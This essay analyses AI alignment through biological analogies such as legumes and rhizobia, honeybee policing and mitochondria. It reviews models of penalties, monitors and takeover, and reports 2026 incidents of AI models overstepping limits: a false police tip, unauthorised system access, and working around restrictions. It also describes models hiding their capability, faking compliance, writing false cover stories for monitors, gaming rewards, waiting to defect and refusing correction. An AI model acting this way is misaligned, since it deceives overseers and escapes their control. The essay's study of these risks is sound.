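This is the condition for deterring cheats, qs > c, from the cheat's side. If x_a is 0.25, σ is 0.8 and q is 0.6, a misaligned variant loses 48 per cent of its resources on average. An aligned variant gives away only 25 per cent, so the misaligned one dies out.

But suppose the monitors are themselves AI systems from the same population, and only the aligned ones report misalignment. If z is the misaligned share of the population, detection falls to q = q₀(1 − z), where q₀ is the detection rate when every monitor is aligned. Misaligned variants then take over if their share exceeds

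1 − x_a/(σq₀)

With q₀ at 0.6 and the other values as before, this tipping point is 1 − 0.25/0.48, or about 0.48 (the average penalty is also 0.48, by coincidence). If 30 per cent of the population is misaligned, the average penalty is 34 per cent and misaligned variants decline. They spread if 60 per cent is misaligned, because the penalty is then only 19 per cent. Monitors from outside the population would keep q at 0.6, so misaligned variants would decline whatever their share. The more an aligned variant gives to humans, the easier it is to displace. If x_a were 0.5, even a single misaligned variant would spread.

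This result assumes that variants grow in proportion to the resources they keep. In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich examine whether natural selection is a good guide to AI development at all. Mohseni allows for deliberate selection by developers, but counts retiring a misaligned variant as a sanction.

Lo and Zhao find that a penalty can be too harsh as well as too weak. They compare four kinds of AI system under human control, leaving out failures and rewards. A self-directed system ignores human demands and risks a penalty, which cuts its growth by a fraction π. A compliant system gives up a fraction of its growth to serve humans. A third kind is self-directed but spends resources on appearing compliant, and a fourth spends resources on escaping human control. Evaluators misjudge 10 per cent of the self-directed and compliant systems, but the other two kinds always avoid the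 penalty.

The table shows how fast each kind of system grows if compliance reduces growth by 10 per cent, false appearances by 15 per cent and escape by 20 per cent. A self-directed system without human control would grow at a rate of 1.

| Penalty π | Self-directed | Compliant | Appears compliant | Escapes control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.910 | 0.891 | 0.850 | 0.800 |
| 0.3 | 0.730 | 0.873 | 0.850 | 0.800 |
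| 0.9 | 0.190 | 0.819 | 0.850 | 0.800 |

Compliance is the most successful strategy only when the penalty is between about 0.123 and 0.556 (for example, 0.3). At a penalty of 0.1, ignoring human demands does best. At 0.9, mistaken penalties reduce compliant systems' growth so much that systems that falsely appear compliant do better.

The harm comes from evaluators' errors. Without them, compliance would beat false appearances at any penalty, because it is less demanding. With an error rate of 20 per cent, only penalties between about 0.16 and 0.28 work, and at 30 per cent none do. The result also assumes that false appearances always fool evaluators. If evaluators sometimes saw through them, a harsh penalty would also reduce the growth of systems that fake compliance.

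Capability tests can create a similar problem. In Mohseni's model, if humans halt every AI they know to be highly capable, aligned and misaligned AIs both gain by hiding their capability, as long as hiding loses them less than the expected benefit of being allowed to continue. If continuing is worth 10 units and tests detect 60 per cent of attempts to hide, that expected benefit is 4 units, so hiding is worthwhile when it loses the AI less than 4. Hiding capability is therefore not evidence of misalignment in this model. The argument assumes that highly capable AIs are rare enough for humans to keep trusting low test results.

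The effects of successful penalties may not last after the penalties end. If humans help all systems equally and no longer control which ones can multiply, aligned lineages grow more slowly because of their alignment and get nothing in return. Lo and Zhao give an example in which alignment reduces growth by 5 per cent and there are 50 AI generations in one human generation. In that time, the ratio of fully aligned to self-directed instances falls to about 8 per cent of its initial value. If aligned instances initially outnumbered self-directed ones by 99 to 1, they would still outnumber them by about 8 to 1 after one human generation, but would be in the minority after two.

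*A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human–AI Coexistence* (Chakraborty, April 2026) had already found that control could be too strong, but for a different reason. Its model tracks how human wellbeing, AI development, governance and conflict influence one another. Humans and AI benefit each other, while governance limits conflict and restrains AI. Coexistence is sure to be stable if the restraining forces are stronger than the mutual reinforcement between humans and AI.

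In Chakraborty's simulations, an index of coexistence reached 0.99 with moderate governance but only 0.32 with none. It reached only 0.35 with excessive governance, which suppressed useful AI development. With moderate governance, 52.5 per cent of 1,225 starting points on a grid led to coexistence, 40.5 per cent to domination by AI and 7 per cent to a lasting state of low benefit. The outcome depended mainly on how developed AI was at the start. The model has no hidden information or strategic adaptation, so an AI cannot fake compliance, which is the danger that makes harsh penalties backfire in Lo and Zhao's model.

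### Who would impose the sanctions?

Targeted help raises the same public-good problem as policing in an insect colony. One person does the work of checking how an AI system has behaved, but everyone may benefit if AI becomes more aligned as a result.

Lo and Zhao model human sanctions on AI with two kinds of people, those who check whether an AI is aligned before helping it and those who help indiscriminately. Suppose aligned AI gives everyone a benefit of 3 units and checking uses up 1. The people who check end up with 2 units and the rest with 3, so checking dies out. Checking can survive if some of the benefit goes only to those who check. If everyone else received only 60 per cent of the 3 units, they would have 1.8, less than the 2 units left to the people who check.

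Even this works only if enough people already check. In the earlier example of restoration without rewards, a lineage that cannot restore itself becomes partly aligned only if humans target their help correctly more than about 86 per cent of the time on average. If people who check are right 95 per cent of the time and the rest are right half the time, about 79 per cent of people must check before there is any alignment to benefit from.

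The model treats these habits as heritable traits that spread through differences in human reproduction, which poorly describes how people decide what to do about AI. Lo and Zhao acknowledge that institutions could change the result. But companies or governments that shared the benefits of checking would have the same reason to leave the checking to one another.

People whom an AI can easily replace also get little leverage from its dependence on humans. Suppose two groups can each supply a component that is worth 40 units to an AI. Each group had 10 units before AI and would have 5 now without a deal. If one asks for 20 units, the other can win the contract by asking for 19, and they keep undercutting each other until the price reaches 5. Both end up worse off than before AI, even though the AI needs the component. They could avoid this by bargaining together. Mohseni concludes that only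 those who control a chokepoint, something the AI cannot get elsewhere, keep their leverage.

In a worked example, 5 per cent of the population controls what the AI needs, such as chips and data centres. This group needs no alignment from the AI to stay as well off as before until θ reaches 0.92. Everyone else needs an alignment of 0.81 when θ is 0.5. But Mohseni also assumed that everyone else has less bargaining power and more to lose from conflict. With the same bargaining power as the controlling group and as much to lose, they needed no alignment at θ = 0.5 either. The size of the gap therefore comes from those two assumptions, although competition between replaceable suppliers is a good reason to expect them to have less bargaining power.

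## How far does the comparison between hosts and humans hold?

A pea plant can punish a poor nodule because it detects how much nitrogen the nodule supplies, controls the carbon that the bacteria live on, and has other nodules to turn to. It can also do so because it keeps the carbon it saves and can act while the poor strain still holds a minority of its nodules. In late 2026, people still control what AI systems run on. But they can be slow to notice when a system misbehaves, and the companies best placed to stop it may lose money by doing so.

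### Noticing bad behaviour

Bacteria in a nodule cannot fake the nitrogen they supply, and little else about them matters to the plant. Much of what people want from AI is harder to measure, such as that it doesn't do things nobody asked for.

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's AI model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. According to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), Anthropic discovered this 72 days later, on 28 September, and told the police on 7 October. The police had not noticed the tip because it went to spam. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes other cases in which Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, or got around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee. Anthropic judged that the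 cases it found had minimal real-world impact.

Another incident took longer to find. In January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 gained unauthorised access to an outside organisation's systems during a cybersecurity test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company's first review, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed this case, which was found only in August. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that a first scan had flagged. The search found no further cases as serious as the four already known. That is reassuring, but the result relies on Claude to judge Claude's behaviour, and in Mohseni's model, monitors from the same population as the systems they watch fail if too many of them are misaligned.

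Peas are slow too, taking weeks to reduce the number of living bacteria in a poor nodule. The delay does little harm if the bacteria stay inside until the nodule breaks down, but a model with internet access can affect the outside world immediately.

Neither incident makes Claude a cheat in the sense used here. Anthropic had told Haiku 4.5 never to log in, enter personal data or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out sending forms. In the January case, Anthropic had told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access. Nothing suggests that either model gained by what it did, the way a cheating strain gains descendants. A developer needs to know why a model failed in order to decide whether to correct the instructions or the model, whereas a plant can starve a failing nodule whatever the cause.

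### What can people withhold?

AI systems need chips, electricity, and people who build, run and repair data centres. Chip makers, power companies, data-centre owners and governments each control part of this supply, and developers control the models. Most other people have no direct control over any of it.

Developers can act fastest. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that Anthropic shut down the automated testing process behind the false tip and turned off Claude's internet access in all internal testing. Customers can put only indirect pressure on the AI. When they withhold their money, the developer loses revenue, but the model changes only if the developer retrains or replaces it.

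### Is there anyone else to turn to?

Customers can choose between rival developers, much as client fish can choose between cleaning stations, but switching helps only if the rival is better. Around the time of the false tip, an agent made by Anthropic's rival OpenAI broke out of a security test and breached the systems of the AI platform Hugging Face. A customer who left Anthropic because of unauthorised actions might find the same problem elsewhere.

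Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that both companies have models far more powerful than their public ones, and that staff are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use. If the companies did so, those models would have no customers, so outsiders could not penalise the strongest systems by switching to a competitor. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe".

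### Who gains by stopping?

A pea plant itself bears the loss from a poor nodule, but an AI developer may bear only part of the harm its model causes. Suppose that withdrawing a model would cost its developer 40 units of revenue and prevent 100 units of harm, only 10 of which would fall on the developer. Society as a whole would gain 60 units, but the developer would lose 30.

Competition makes this worse, because rivals can take customers from a company that stops. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) expect companies that insist on strict human oversight to fall behind those that hand more control to AI.

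Developers do sometimes hold back. Anthropic told Mills that it had delayed part of the training of a recent model to allow more security work. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have taken steps such as slowing releases or pausing some training, but neither is stopping. They have also signed a joint letter on "pacing" AI development. A joint slowdown would reduce what each company loses to the other, but each would still gain by breaking the agreement unless someone could detect and penalise violations. In September 2026, technology leaders signed a self-policing agreement at the White House. President Trump called the agreement "morally binding", according to ABC News.

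### Acting before it is too late

Peas punish a mediocre strain less once it fills most of their nodules, because they then need the nitrogen it supplies. People could lose leverage over AI in a similar way. Noah Smith's *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024, reposted 2026) imagines AI taking over doctors' work for ten years before humans return to it, by which time the medical schools would have withered. Smith presents this as a problem for workers who have to retrain, but it would also leave patients with no alternative to an AI doctor that served them badly.

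The supply of skilled people who could do the work instead of AI can shrink even before AI is good enough to replace them. Kulveit and colleagues point out that people have less reason to learn a skill, and companies less reason to teach it, once they expect AI to take over the work. Replacing a generation of doctors would take many years, whereas a plant can grow new nodules in weeks.

### A partner that can wait

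Bacteria do not plan, so a strain that fixes nitrogen on one pea plant is not waiting for a chance to stop. Some cheats do have good timing, such as the yucca moth that lays its eggs after the plant has stopped dropping fruit, but natural selection took many generations to produce it. An AI that could plan might time its cheating well on the first attempt.

Suppose an AI could seize 50 units of resources now, with an 80 per cent chance that people would detect this and make it lose 100. Seizing them would lose it 30 units on average, so it behaves well. If it expects to be beyond punishment in five years, it can wait and take the 50 units then. A harsher penalty would give it a stronger reason to behave well now but would make no difference later. Good behaviour under threat is therefore weak evidence of what such an AI would do once the threat had gone. Honeybee workers don't plan in this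 way, but their behaviour changes similarly: many more of them lay eggs when the colony loses its queen and policing stops.

There is some evidence that current models can mislead the people monitoring them. Mills's sources say the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a false "cover story" to satisfy monitors. This ability would help an AI that was waiting for its chance, but it does not show that any model is waiting.

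The incidents that Anthropic reported in October look different. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the company describes most of them as "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it cannot complete a task. A system biding its time would have good reason to avoid such conspicuous behaviour. But a model that was better at waiting would leave fewer incidents to find, so we can infer little about stronger models from these cases.

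### Breeding a better partner

Developers, unlike plants, can also change a partner directly. A legume can only give some strains an advantage over others. Fortune reports that Anthropic responded to the October incidents by modifying its training to make further misbehaviour less likely.

This makes AI development more like domestication, a comparison Mohseni takes from Boudry and Friederich. A farmer who decides which animals breed does not need them to fear punishment. If developers could reliably choose a model's traits, they could remove a harmful tendency even where sanctions were too weak to deter it.

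But breeders can select only for what they can observe. Soybean breeders working in fertile soil may have weakened their crop's sanctions without noticing, because the loss did not show in yields. AI training has a similar weakness. Models learn partly through trial and error, with rewards for passing tests. Mills reports that more capable models are better at gaming these rewards, including by bypassing safety guardrails.

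Mohseni calculates how an AI would bargain if it learned to care about an imperfect measure of human welfare. If its alignment is 0.8, but only half of the measure reflects human welfare and the other half never changes, it bargains like an AI with an alignment of 0.67 that cares about human welfare itself. Deliberate training gives people more control than any host has, but how much more depends on how well they can measure what they want.

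### When the weaker partner is no longer needed

So far, people have been in the position of the plant, but they could end up like the bacteria, supplying a service that a more powerful partner no longer needs.

Very unequal partners can stay together for a long time, as mitochondria and their host cells have. Mohseni replies that such relationships last because the stronger partner still needs the weaker one or controls its reproduction. For instance, most mitochondrial genes have moved to the cell's nucleus, which puts the cell in control. If people survived alongside AI only on such terms, they would be the domesticated partner.

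*Monocercomonoides*, a single-celled organism, lost its mitochondrion after acquiring a biochemical pathway that made the mitochondrion unnecessary. Partner fidelity feedback usually protects mitochondria, but it cannot protect a partner whose work no longer makes a difference. Even a very old partnership can therefore end when one side no longer needs the other. One example is not enough to estimate how often partners become unnecessary, and most eukaryotic cells still need their mitochondria.

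Mohseni's other example is the horse. The number of horses and mules in the United States fell by more than half after tractors and motor vehicles replaced them. Smith explains that horse feed had become cheaper, but horses also took up urban land and people's time, which had more profitable uses. *On comparative advantage and AGI* notes that people still keep some horses, largely for entertainment. Those horses survive because people like having them, which is closer to what Mohseni calls care than to exchange.

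People own today's AI systems and make the laws that govern them, whereas horses never owned the tractors that replaced them or voted on how to use the land. The comparison with horses is therefore strongest for a future in which people have lost that control.

### Would people still have work?

Smith (2024) argues that people could keep well-paid jobs even if AI became better than them at everything. The argument relies on comparative advantage, which means being better at one task relative to one's other options. Suppose that in an hour, a unit of computing power can produce $1,000 of value by running an AI doctor or $2,000 by running an AI engineer, while a human doctor produces only $200. It still makes sense to use the AI as an engineer and the human as a doctor, because together they produce $2,200.

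This works only while computing power is scarce. Smith argues that it will stay scarce however much people build, because a richer society will find more valuable uses for it. But human workers also need energy, and if companies can turn more energy into more computing power, the owners of AI might outbid people for electricity and even food. Smith doubts that energy will be the only bottleneck, because chip factories are also becoming much more expensive. Smith also expects governments to step in if necessary, and in the 2026 repost describes the essay as a case for some limit on the land and energy that data centres use.

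Mohseni replies that adding something is not enough if people need more than they add. In Smith's example, the doctor adds $200 of the $2,200, about 9 per cent. An AI that controlled the resources and cared nothing for people would therefore leave them at most that share. *Why I'm worried about job loss* similarly points out that comparative advantage does not determine wages or the number of jobs in ordinary labour markets.

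The reply is sound, but it describes a different situation from Smith's. Smith assumes that people own the AI and receive its profits, so they could be well off even if their work added very little. Smith lists the possibility that AI will demand ownership for itself as a separate worry. The disagreement is therefore less about comparative advantage than about whether people will keep control of AI and share what it produces.

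### Would governments still protect people?

Kulveit and colleagues give reasons to doubt that governments would keep protecting people as Smith expects. People influence the economy and the state deliberately, for example by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, but also because these systems need their work. According to figures that Kulveit and colleagues cite, about 60 per cent of US economic output has gone to workers for over a century. If AI did most of the work, strikes would lose their force, and a state that lived on taxes from AI profits would have less reason to listen to its citizens.

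In this account, institutions correspond to the host, people to the partners that supply a service, and AI to nitrogen fertiliser. Fertilised *Lotus japonicus* plants invested less in their rhizobia whether or not the strain could help them. Institutions might likewise neglect people who had done nothing wrong, even if every AI system did exactly what its owner wanted.

The evidence for this is suggestive. Mohseni cites research by political scientist Michael Ross to support the claim that states tend to be less accountable when they depend little on their citizens' taxes. But such states may differ from others in many other ways, and existing institutions may outlast the conditions that produced them. For instance, pensioners keep their votes and incomes after they stop working. But their countries still need other people's labour, so we can't infer from their example what would happen if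 nobody's labour were needed.

### Could law or trade replace dependence?

The legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein propose giving AI systems the right to make contracts and own property. By Mohseni's account, they argue that this would let humans and AI trade repeatedly, to the benefit of both. An AI would then have a reason to keep its promises, much as a cleaner fish has a reason not to bite a client that might return.

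Mohseni objects that this reason disappears as AI becomes independent. If an AI expects ten years of trade with people, worth 10 units a year, it would lose 100 units by seizing 50 now. If the value of that trade falls to 3 units a year, the AI would lose only 30, so seizing the 50 would be worthwhile. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge this limit by setting aside the most capable AI systems, which may need nothing from people. Their proposal could still help during the transition.

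Law might also last because AI systems need it to deal with one another. An AI that took human property might then lose the trust of its other trading partners. Mohseni replies that if AI systems enforce the law, the outcome for people depends on how much those systems care about them. That may be too strong, because an enforcer can protect someone for its own reasons. Honeybee workers that eat one another's eggs protect the queen's sons, though not necessarily for her sake. But AI systems could still agree on laws that protect only themselves.

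In 2024, Matthew Barnett argued that an AI that no longer needs people also has less reason to harm them. Mohseni partly agrees. If an AI can get everything it wants without taking what people have, the mutualism ends but people are no worse off than before AI. Trouble arises if people and the AI want the same land, energy or materials, as they would if the AI could always use more resources.

Even then, people would be safe if the AI would lose more than it gained by attacking or dispossessing them. Mohseni expects this protection to fade as AI grows more capable, but the share of resources that people need could shrink too. Suppose they need 1 per cent of resources and could destroy 2 per cent of the AI's output. If the AI makes both itself and people's resources ten times as productive, the figures fall to 0.1 and 0.2 per cent, and the AI still does better to leave people alone. The protection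 fails if the AI also learns to prevent the damage, as a more capable AI probably could.

Mohseni also replies to Barnett that an AI could leave people fed, housed and unharmed while refusing to let them correct it. Whether they would then be worse off than before AI depends on how much they value that control.
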